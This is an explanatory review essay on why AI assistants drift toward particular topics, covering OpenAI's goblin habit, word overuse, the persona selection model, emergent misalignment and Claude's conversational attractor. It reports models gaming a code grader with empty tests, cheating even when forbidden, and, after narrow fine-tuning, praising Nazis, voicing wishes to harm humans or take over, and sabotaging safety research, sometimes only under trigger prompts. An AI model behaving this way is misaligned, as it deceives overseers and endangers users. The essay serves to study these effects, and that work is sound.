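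Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to a default persona that affects the model's behaviour under every prompt. Their results suggest that rewarding goblins under a Nerdy prompt may not be enough to spread them to other prompts, which complicates OpenAI's account. The two could both be right if ChatGPT already mentioned goblins sometimes by default, and the Nerdy training strengthened a habit the personalities shared. Nobody has tested this on OpenAI's models. The experiment also used supervised examples that all contained goblins, whereas OpenAI's model learned from rewards for its own answers, only some of which mentioned them.

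A second experiment did use reinforcement learning, though the habit it studied was cheating. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could fool by writing its own empty test. They used a system prompt describing an expert programmer during training, and under that prompt the model ended up cheating in 49.8% of its answers. It also cheated in 41.8% of answers with no system prompt, and in 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to. A habit learned from rewards can therefore persist without the prompt used in training, even when a new prompt forbids it.

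In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy. They added a KL penalty for changes in the model's behaviour with no system prompt, while letting it learn under the training prompt. In the first experiment, this cut the Llama model's goblin rate under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1% and slightly raised the rate under the training prompt. In the second, it nearly eliminated the cheating and kept most of the improvement in programming. An ordinary penalty under the training prompt also stopped the cheating, but it held back much of the useful learning.

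### How the goblins outlived the Nerdy personality

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often afterward. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is the best evidence that the habit could continue without the Nerdy prompt or the users who selected it.

OpenAI explains the return as a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word. The model then uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training. The developer uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on those examples is even more likely to use the word.

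When training switches from rewards to supervised fine-tuning on examples, the model learns to match the frequencies in those examples, much as it does in pretraining. If 4% of the examples contain a goblin, training pushes the model towards 4%, even if the original reward no longer exists. The examples also don't record why the person or model that wrote them chose a particular word.

Such a loop weakens the penalty's protection. The penalty measures distance from the starting model, but the starting model changes when each new model learns from the last one's answers. If a reward doubles the odds of a motif in each generation, and each generation begins where the previous one ended, a motif that starts at 0.2% reaches 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6%, 3.1% and then 6.0%. Each model stays close to the one before it, but the fifth uses the motif 30 times as often as the original.

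When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The finding supports the loop, but OpenAI did not say how many of the examples a model had written. It also did not report training a model without them to see whether it stopped mentioning goblins.

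OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the creatures as soon as they tested the model in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin.

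For Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model never to mention the six creatures, or any other animal, unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, and it became public on GitHub before the company had explained it. The instruction only suppressed the habit, which was still in the model, and OpenAI later published a command that removes the instruction for users who like the goblins.

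### Words that assistants overuse

Overused words such as "delve" allow a broader test of this view, because they occur in models from several companies and outsiders can study them. A reward that favours a word could favour a topic in the same way.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, examined 26.7 million biomedical abstracts and found that "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They identified 21 words that had become more common for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. These words were far less common in material that a model might have trained on, including Wikipedia, news and arXiv abstracts, than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Juzek and Ward found no support for a popular theory that the words come from varieties of English, such as Nigerian English, spoken by the people who rate answers.

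That left human feedback as a possible cause. In this kind of training, people compare two answers and choose the better one. Many developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict such choices and score new answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how reward models pick up patterns of style from the choices. The best-known pattern is length, and models trained on those scores learn to pad their answers with repetition and empty phrases. Models could learn to overuse certain words in the same way. However, when Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words, they found no clear preference.

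Juzek and Ward tried again with a better design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They first compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, the base model and the assistant, called Instruct. They gave each version the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had it continue them. The adjective "nuanced" occurred 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the assistant's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

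This is good evidence that the overuse begins after pretraining. It does not isolate human feedback as the cause, because Instruct had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward consider feedback the most plausible cause and designed an experiment to test this.

The researchers had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, then selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the favoured words and the other had few. To approximate the workforce that technology companies often hire for rating, they recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa. After excluding inattentive and implausibly fast participants, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% chose the version with more of the favoured words.

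The statistical support for this small preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all the ratings as independent even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but its very low p-value comes from testing whether the preference differs from zero rather than from 50%, which would mean no preference. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the plausible range runs from roughly 49% to 55.5% and includes 50%.

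If the preference is real, it could still have a noticeable effect. A standard model of such choices gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the rewards of the two answers. A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.096. With *β* = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the favoured version by 2.6. A leaning too slight for any rater to notice could thus more than double the frequency of a style.

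However, it would not explain the most extreme words. With the same *β*, raters would have to prefer "nuanced" about 61% of the time for it to become as common as it did. In the experiment, participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words only 46.6% of the time when that abstract contained "nuanced", and 54.5% of the time in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have recognised the word as typical of AI and reacted against it. This is plausible, since the people who rated answers for earlier models would not have had that association, but it needs a separate test.

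Studies of whole phrases don't settle the cause either. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) discusses a figure of speech in which a writer says something and then corrects it for emphasis. The paper calls human feedback "probably the decisive" source of its overuse but acknowledges extrapolating this from research on single words. *Not X, but When* (2026) provides evidence against blaming preference training in general. It counts a related Mandarin construction in twelve versions of openly available models, some base models and others with supervised fine-tuning or preference training. Ten of the twelve used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing and 2.38 to 8.68 in commercial models.

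So preference training doesn't always produce the habit. The cause may be the particular answers and scores that commercial developers use, or some other difference between their models and these smaller open ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the mechanism behind the overused words is still unsettled, and they found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

### Why the creatures were there to reward

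The goblin investigation explains how a habit grew and spread, but not why a model trying out playful answers wrote about goblins in the first place.

ChatGPT's use of "gremlin" and "goblin" seems to predate GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a post by a language blogger, dates the first "gremlin" in the blogger's own chats to 23 November 2024, when the model was GPT-4o, and the first "goblin" to 27 March 2025. The blogger connects the words with Tumblr and Reddit, whose users jokingly call themselves gremlins and goblins, and notes that OpenAI reportedly arranged to train on data from both sites in 2024. The words seemed to appear mainly in casual conversation.

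One person's chats cannot establish a trend, and Ace Linguist admits that the timing of the data is unknown. But the suggestion fits well with OpenAI's account, which says the habit "may have started earlier". Web text could have taught the model that a certain kind of playful writer mentions goblins, and the Nerdy reward could then have made the habit more common. Earlier rounds of post-training could also have started it. OpenAI has not released counts from each stage of training, which could show where the habit began.

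### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can confirm only parts of the goblin story because the central evidence is in private rewards, training outputs and user conversations. The public instruction in Codex shows that the company considered the creatures a problem. Arena, a site where people compare models, plotted how often successive GPT models used creature words and confirmed the rise in its own traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena's statement that it had added no instruction against mentioning the creatures.

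That post also describes some quick tests, run before OpenAI published its explanation, that found few goblins. Asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 mentioned none in ten answers. The post takes this as evidence against a side effect of human feedback, which it says should have appeared in answers to simple questions. But ten answers are too few to find a rare habit. If one answer in fifty contained a goblin, ten answers would include none 82% of the time. Several of the tests also asked for a single word, which leaves no room for a metaphor.

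*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also collects guesses made before the explanation came out. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters had really liked goblins and that training had exaggerated their feedback. A commenter later said he was right, but OpenAI never said whether people or a program produced the Nerdy scores. The published account identifies the reward but doesn't show what in it favoured the creatures.

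Goblins are also an unusually easy side effect to find. *the goblins are the paperclips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the side effect came down to a single noun, which a text search can detect. A reward could also change how a model frames ambiguous questions or formats its answers, and a search for particular words would miss those changes.

The rewards explanation therefore has its strongest support in habits that recur in single answers, where a developer can compare the scores of answers with and without the habit. Rewards could also explain the lighthouses, the name Elias and Claude Mythos Preview's references to Mark Fisher, but establishing this would take a similar audit of the rewards behind those models. Under-trained tokens can cause strange answers without any reward. The conversations between copies of Claude are harder to explain by rewards. A reward for warm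 or thoughtful replies might favour each small step towards cosmic unity, but scoring one reply at a time does not by itself explain why thirty turns lead so consistently to the same subject.

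## The view that drift comes from the character the model plays

According to the character explanation, an assistant's favourite subjects are traits of the character the model plays. A model learns to write many characters, and developers then train it to write one in particular, which has interests they did not intend. Similarly, a character in a novel might keep mentioning Mark Fisher because the author imagined the kind of person who reads him, and that person probably has other recognisable tastes.

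### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues set out this idea in February 2026 as the persona selection model. They begin with what a model must learn to predict text. In one of their examples, a base model completes a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible continuation has to fit what each of them knows and wants. To continue a forum discussion, the model similarly has to account for the members' different goals and ways of writing. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to produce a wide range of personas, including real people, fictional characters and robots from science fiction.

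A base model can act as a crude assistant if someone gives it a document laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant". It continues the document with lines that character might plausibly say. Marks and colleagues argue that a post-trained model still works in basically this way, and that post-training mainly refines the Assistant's personality, preferences and beliefs.

Every training example then counts as evidence about the Assistant. If the example pairs a prompt *x* with an answer *y*, training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer *x* with *y*. For two candidate characters, A and B, the ideal version of this update is Bayes' rule:

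odds of A over B after the example = odds before × P(*y*|*x*, A) / P(*y*|*x*, B)

If Assistant A is ten times as likely as Assistant B to give an answer, that answer raises the odds of A relative to B tenfold. Post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the text of a conversation can favour one over another. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can teach new skills and that a model sometimes stops playing the character.

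### The gaps in the Assistant's character

Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several writers since 2022. The version most relevant to topic drift is in nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025), which describes the Assistant as an underspecified character. When developers first trained a model to play a helpful AI assistant, the pretraining text contained no real examples of one. The developers' instructions and example answers established that the Assistant was helpful and harmless but left the model to fill in most of the character's personality. Later models could draw on what people had written about earlier ones.

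*llms roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that fictional robots were poor guides because they usually did more than answer messages and often spoke in a stiff, scientific way. A commenter on *the void* compares the model's task to writing dialogue for an alien called a xyzzy. The writer may know the xyzzy's planet and climate, but has to invent an answer when asked about its favourite video games, and then builds on that answer.

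Bayes' rule shows why post-training might not change such details. Suppose two candidate Assistants are equally kind and competent, but one loves philosophy and the other loves football. If the training examples give neither a chance to mention its interest, both predict the examples equally well. The ratio in the formula is then 1 for every example, so even a million examples would not change the odds set by pretraining.

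In the comments on the essay, the user evhub argued that text about misbehaving AI might shift the odds between a good and a bad persona by "a couple bits", or a factor of about four, while post-training has an effect many orders of magnitude larger. Another commenter replied that many characters would behave well throughout training, so pretraining text could still determine which of them the model ends up with. This reply is especially convincing for harmless interests, which developers have little reason to test during post-training.

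Claude's invented biography is consistent with this view. *llms roleplay characters* describes the AI researcher Guive Assadi's collection of preferences Claude has reported and personal details it has made up. Claude said its favourite film was *The Godfather*, and it claimed to live in San Francisco and to be a philosophy professor. Assadi had never seen it claim to be a teenage mother or a long-haul truck driver. The post argues that Anthropic had asked for someone kind, curious and open-minded, and the model made up personal details to fit that description.

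Anecdotes can't show how often Claude says such things. But the character explanation fits Claude Mythos Preview's references to Mark Fisher and Thomas Nagel better than simple word frequency does, because a certain kind of well-read person might often bring up Fisher.

### Other characters that show through

Some odd answers make more sense if the model is playing a human character. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it would deliver products in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". A developer would have little reason to reward either claim, but the first would be natural for a human shopkeeper and the second for a human science writer.

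The model can also draw on fictional AI. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the beginning of its private reasoning themselves, ending with "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the goal of the runaway AI in a well-known thought experiment. The researchers supplied the words "secret goal", so the answer is not evidence that Claude has one. It does show which subject the model produces when it has to complete that phrase, though an ability to finish a familiar sentence would explain the answer almost as well.

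Experiments that change the training are more informative. In one, researchers trained a language model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, stating, for example, that the United States had 38 states. According to the persona selection model, the training led the language model to play the kind of character who would use such names, most likely someone living at the time.

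In another experiment, researchers trained a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer. Owain Evans, whose team ran the experiment, told Qureshi (2026) on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that they had carefully excluded politics from the training. The model nevertheless called itself Hitler and expressed his political views when asked about them. The team got a similar effect with US presidents. These results show that a character can bring in a subject that appears in none of the examples used to train it.

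### From insecure code to harming humans

The best-known evidence for the character explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a dataset that, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers containing security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them.

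When asked about things unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. *llms roleplay characters* reports that affected models gave such answers 20% to 40% of the time, compared with never before the extra training.

In a follow-up, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) compared four models. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o score how well aligned the answers were, from 0 to 100.

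| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The secure-code control left the two GPT models about as well aligned as before, so fine-tuning on code alone cannot explain their decline. The Qwen models lost several points even with secure code, which suggests that some of their decline came from fine-tuning in general.

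The effect also extends beyond code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports it after training on incorrect advice in several fields, with subtly wrong answers producing slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones. But the effect is less consistent than these results might suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, twice each. Some became misaligned in both runs, others in only one. The paper also cites earlier work that found no effect from insecure code in Qwen3-32B.

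Marks and colleagues explain the effect by asking what sort of person would secretly put flaws in a customer's code. Such a person might be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and training makes all of these characters more likely. The Assistant then behaves like them in other conversations.

In principle, the model could instead learn a character who sabotages Python code but is otherwise good. This character fits the training examples as well as a thoroughly malicious one does. Evans told Qureshi that the malicious character was probably more likely even before the model saw those examples, because generally bad people and characters are common in the pretraining text, while good ones with a single, very specific vice hardly appear in it. But he also said, "we don't have a full explanation of exactly why this happens."

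### Why a request for bad code changes the result

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that users openly asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. These models did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

If training only taught the model to imitate answers, this would be surprising, because the answers were identical. The persona selection model predicts it. Suppose that the odds of a malicious Assistant over a helpful one begin at 1 to 10,000. A malicious character slips a flaw into half of its answers, and a helpful one makes such a mistake in 1% of them. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.01 = 50, and after three of them the malicious character is ahead:

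1/10,000 × 50³ = 12.5

Now suppose the user has asked for the flaw and both characters comply 90% of the time. The ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 10,000 no matter how many examples follow. Real training is much less tidy, as the affected models' many ordinary answers show, but the contrast between the two cases doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Developers use this idea in inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts so that unwanted behaviour looks acceptable. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented these other behaviours. Marks and colleagues compare the two kinds of training to a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

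### Traits that appear only in certain contexts

The technique is less effective than it first appeared. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models trained on the openly requested insecure code. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers added wording about preparing materials for a class, which resembled the training prompts, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

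Mixing in good examples can hide a trait in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip. They also trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in normal use and rose to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer in a Python template.

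A developer can easily miss topic drift by testing with the wrong prompts. A model may go off topic only when a prompt resembles the examples that taught it the habit, much as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were concentrated under the Nerdy prompt.

Some of the triggers are hard to explain by the character the model plays. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with a system prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without that prompt, but did so almost every time with it. However, they also called themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers when a prompt forbade unexpected characters, whereas an actor who understood that instruction would have avoided the role.

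*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports something similar with an invented marker for a "quarantine" setting. Models often still behaved badly when the instruction containing the marker was negated, although results varied widely between training runs. The models seem to have learned to switch characters partly in response to particular words, largely regardless of what the whole sentence means. Dubiński and colleagues call the result "conditional personas". This is compatible with the persona selection model, which lets the conversation influence the character, but the language model's choice of character is much cruder than the comparison with an author suggests.

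### Does the misbehaving model have one character?

If bad training examples simply replaced the Assistant with a villain, that villain should have a consistent view of itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad answers, then showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled.

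The models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet in ten attempts at each test question, the legal model gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of the questions, and the security model to 97%.

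Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent a new character will be. Their result could still fit the model if training changed some of the Assistant's traits but left its self-description mostly alone. For anyone investigating drift, asking a language model about its interests is therefore a poor substitute for counting the topics it writes about.

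Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages the model's ability to play distinct characters. They asked models to answer 30 moral questions as each of 100 personas, and repeated this ten times. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Across the four models, a measure of how consistently a persona repeated its answers fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. Much of the instability therefore came from fine-tuning itself, and only the difference between the two results is evidence that harmful examples do additional damage.

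*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. This could explain many of the harmful answers without the model taking on a new character. It explains less well why a model fine-tuned on old bird names answers as if it lived in an earlier century, since safety training doesn't teach a model that it is living in the 21st.

### The danger of explaining everything

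A more general objection is that the persona selection model can explain almost any result after the fact. Careless or poorly trained programmers write most insecure code, and few of them want to harm anyone. If training on insecure code had produced a friendly but sloppy Assistant, supporters could have said that this was the character to expect.

One reply is that the training examples look worse than ordinary carelessness, because every answer contains a flaw. If a careless programmer writes flawed code 20% of the time and a malicious one 90%, each example multiplies the odds of malice by 4.5. Ten examples multiply them by more than three million, which would outweigh the fact that careless programmers are much more common. However, a programmer who knows nothing about security might also produce a flaw every time, and more examples would not rule that person out. The prediction depends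 on which characters the model has learned and how common they are, and nobody measured this before the experiment.

Marks and colleagues themselves discuss outputs so unlike human behaviour that they seem to conflict with this view. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered that it wasn't, and then corrected itself in the same reply. Certain strings of near-gibberish can also make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

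They argue that such cases still fit the persona selection model, because an author can write a character badly. A character might give the wrong boiling point for water because the author doesn't know the right one. They suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 had learned two incompatible things about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable and that it answers "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. They compare using the gibberish strings to getting the author drunk.

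These explanations are reasonable for individual mistakes, but very few answers can count against the theory if a human-like answer supports it and a bizarre one only shows that the model played the character poorly.

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave, but they do not know how complete the explanation is. The possibilities range from a model that has no aims of its own and runs the Assistant like an operating system, to an alien agent that only wears the Assistant as a mask. One of their tests suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task Claude likes and one it dislikes. The model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result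 1% of the time. The base model usually gave both results about equal probability.

Proponents of this view also accept that it may become less useful as developers do more post-training, since models may learn behaviour that no character in the pretraining text had.

### Putting the explanation to a test

Marks and colleagues say that behaviour extremely unlike that of any real person or fictional character would count against their view. A more useful test for topic drift would state the expected subjects in advance. Researchers could ask a base model to write dialogue for many characters, such as accountants and playful, nerdy mentors, using prompts that don't mention creatures. If the mentors brought up goblins no more often than the accountants did, the character would not explain the goblins. OpenAI has not published such a count.

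The goblins are also a difficult case for this view because the Nerdy prompt openly asked for playful language, so it should have worked like an inoculation prompt. Playful answers would then be weak evidence about the default Assistant, and the habit should have stayed mostly with the Nerdy personality. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small models to mention goblins under distinctive character prompts. A defender of the view could answer that OpenAI's prompt requested playfulness but never goblins, so the goblins were still evidence about the Assistant itself. That is possible, but such an explanation is easy to come up with once the result is known.

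Character does little to explain the strange answers to under-trained tokens. It explains the lighthouses only slightly better, since models from four developers would all need to play an author with a taste for them. It best explains interests that fit together, such as the philosophers Claude favours. It could also explain why two copies of Claude would enjoy discussing consciousness, but not why they drop every other subject within thirty turns, which people with a favourite subject do not usually do.

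## The view that drift comes from the conversation itself

Before each reply, a chat program normally gives the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. According to the conversation explanation, coherent text tends to stay with its themes, so a leaning too weak to notice in a single answer can grow during a long exchange, even though the model's parameters don't change.

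This kind of growth is most likely when two copies of one model talk to each other, because they share the same leaning, each takes the other's replies as input, and no person is present to change the subject.

### How a small leaning compounds

Suppose that a theme has a 2% chance of appearing in a reply at the start of a conversation, and that its odds grow by 15% with every turn. After thirty turns the odds are

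0.02/0.98 × 1.15³⁰ ≈ 0.0204 × 66.2 ≈ 1.35

and the chance that a reply contains the theme is 1.35/2.35, or about 57%. It passes 8% around the tenth turn and 25% at the twentieth. Someone who read only the first ten turns would most likely not see the theme at all. The calculation simplifies matters by raising the odds at every turn, including turns in which the theme has not come up.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. After thirty turns, the theme reaches 26% if the rate is 10% a turn and 83% if it is 20%.

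In ordinary use, the user's messages counteract this growth by adding text on other subjects, such as a tax form or a spreadsheet. If each message lowers the theme's odds by 10%, the odds grow by a factor of 1.15 × 0.90 = 1.035 per turn, and the theme reaches only 5.4% after thirty turns. A 13% reduction per message would cancel the growth almost exactly and keep the theme at 2%. If this explanation is right, drift should be common in long conversations without a task and much rarer in those where the user keeps returning to one.

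### What the copies of Claude Opus 4 wrote

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes conversations in which copies of the model talked to each other with no task, only prompts such as "You have complete freedom." In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely, and then to write spiritual or poetic text. By the thirtieth turn, many were using Sanskrit words, exchanging emoji or sending blank messages.

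Anthropic counted the words in 200 conversations of thirty turns each. The table shows some of the most frequent.

| Word | Average uses per conversation | Share of conversations | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| dance | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| eternal | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| love | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |
| universe | 37.6 | 99% | 267 |

Any long discussion of consciousness will use the word "consciousness" many times. The words "dance" and "eternal" are better evidence that different conversations converge on the same themes, because they are rarely needed to discuss machine minds.

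A more extreme example is the spiral emoji, which appeared in only 16.5% of the conversations but 2,725 times in one of them. The average across all 200 conversations was 15.0, so that one conversation accounts for about nine-tenths of all the spirals. One would expect this if a reply made of spirals makes another such reply more likely.

Anthropic called the end state of these conversations the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that conversations move towards from many different starting points and then tend to stay in. The best evidence that this state is an attractor comes from automated evaluations that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, instead of letting it converse freely. About 13% of these interactions reached the same state within fifty turns. In one, an automated auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Claude began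 by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and a scheme for laundering cryptocurrency, but ended by writing about a gateless gate and a pathless path. Anthropic had not observed any other comparable state.

Drift occurred in 13% of conversations with a task and in most conversations without one, as the arithmetic predicts. The comparison is loose, however, because the evaluations also differed from the free conversations in their prompts and in who the other speaker was.

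The length of the conversation also matters. When the researchers let the copies end the conversation whenever they chose, the copies stopped after about seven turns on average. These shorter conversations still moved through consciousness and gratitude but usually ended before the spiritual stage. So part of the drift comes from requiring the two copies to keep replying after they would have stopped.

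### A slight bias, repeated

The best-known explanation of this drift is Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2025. Alexander begins with an example from image generation. When people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a photograph exactly, then to reproduce the copy, and so on, the people in the picture gradually turned into grotesque caricatures of Black people, regardless of who was in the original. Alexander suggests that the model had a very slight bias towards showing racial diversity, perhaps because developers had corrected an earlier tendency to draw only white people. The bias is barely visible in one copy but grows with each further copy.

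On this account, Claude has a slight bias towards spiritual subjects. The bias is too small to affect its answer to a specific question, such as one about flatworm genetics, but it accumulates when two copies of Claude talk to each other without a set subject.

Alexander takes the source of the bias from the character explanation, saying that the character that best fitted what Anthropic wanted Claude to be was "kind of a hippie". Repetition then turns this bias into drift. Alexander calls this just a theory, and the comparison with pictures has a weakness. A copied picture changes because the model cannot reproduce it exactly and so adds an error at every step, whereas each reply in a conversation is supposed to develop the previous one.

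The magazine *Asterisk* interviewed Sam Bowman and Fish of Anthropic for *Claude Finds God*, published in July 2025. Bowman thought Alexander's account was "about right". He said that in fine-tuning, for whatever reason, the models learn to take conversations in a warmer and more open-hearted direction, and that fifty repetitions of this produce mantras and spiral emoji. When the copies have a subject to discuss, he said, they talk about it until they reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion, and then move into the blissful state.

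Kyle Fish had more doubts. He wasn't surprised that two copies would go to an extreme, but he was surprised that it was nearly always the spiritual one. He suggested that many leanings may be present and that this one happens to be "subtly stronger than the rest". The arithmetic of compounding only partly supports that suggestion. If two themes start out equally likely, and one grows by 15% a turn and the other by 10%, the odds of the first after thirty turns are only about 3.8 times those of the second. With such a subtle advantage, a fair number of conversations should end somewhere else. The spiritual theme would need a larger advantage or a head start to dominate as it did.

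Nearly all the conversations turned to the topic of consciousness almost at once, which is too fast for compounding to explain. The copies knew that they were talking to another AI and had nothing else to do, and their own nature was an obvious subject. Compounding is needed only to explain what came afterwards.

The later part of these conversations is harder to explain. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, pointed out that if each copy exaggerates what the other has just written, the conversation should become more and more manic, but instead it winds down. Bowman described many empty turns followed by a single candle emoji. Fish agreed that a simple feedback loop would predict ever deeper philosophical discussion of consciousness. The actual conversations moved from ordinary discussion to speculation, then manic bliss, then calm and silence.

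A defender of compounding can reply that the rate of growth need not stay the same, because each phase of the conversation changes the model's input. After a long exchange of thanks, for example, a short farewell is more likely than another argument. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the explanation depend on training, where the model learned which kinds of text lead to which.

### Do other models have endpoints of their own?

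If conversation alone determined where drift leads, every model would drift to the same place. Ko and Geiping (2026) tested this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had pairs of models debate each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models.

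The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers with a program that gives similar texts similar numbers. They then subtracted the average for each topic, so that those numbers reflected how the model argued more than what the debate was about. The study therefore measures drift in manner and framing better than drift in topic.

To find out whether each model had its own endpoint, they calculated a basin separation score. It compares the gap between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour with the spread among the model's own final replies:

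*S*(*A*) = min *d*²(*A*, *B*) / *W*(*A*)

Here *W*(*A*) is the average squared distance of model *A*'s final replies from their mean, *d*²(*A*, *B*) is the average squared distance between a final reply by *A* and one by *B*, and the minimum is over all other models. Ko and Geiping read a score above 1 as a sign that the endpoints are separate. All eight models they tested scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

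That threshold is too easy to pass. The squared distance between the two sets can be split up as

*d*²(*A*, *B*) = *W*(*A*) + *W*(*B*) + *D*²

where *D* is the distance between the two means. The score is therefore always above 1, whatever the models do. Two models with exactly the same endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. They may still differ, because a difference along a few of the 384 dimensions can be consistent and yet small beside the total spread. But the score alone does not establish it.

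The study's other results are stronger evidence than the score. The debates started in a shared region and moved apart as they went on. When Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing roles with a neutral one, "discussant", for both speakers, the models still separated, so the separation did not come from the instruction to argue. When they repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, which change the random choices in sampling, the debates ended in similar places.

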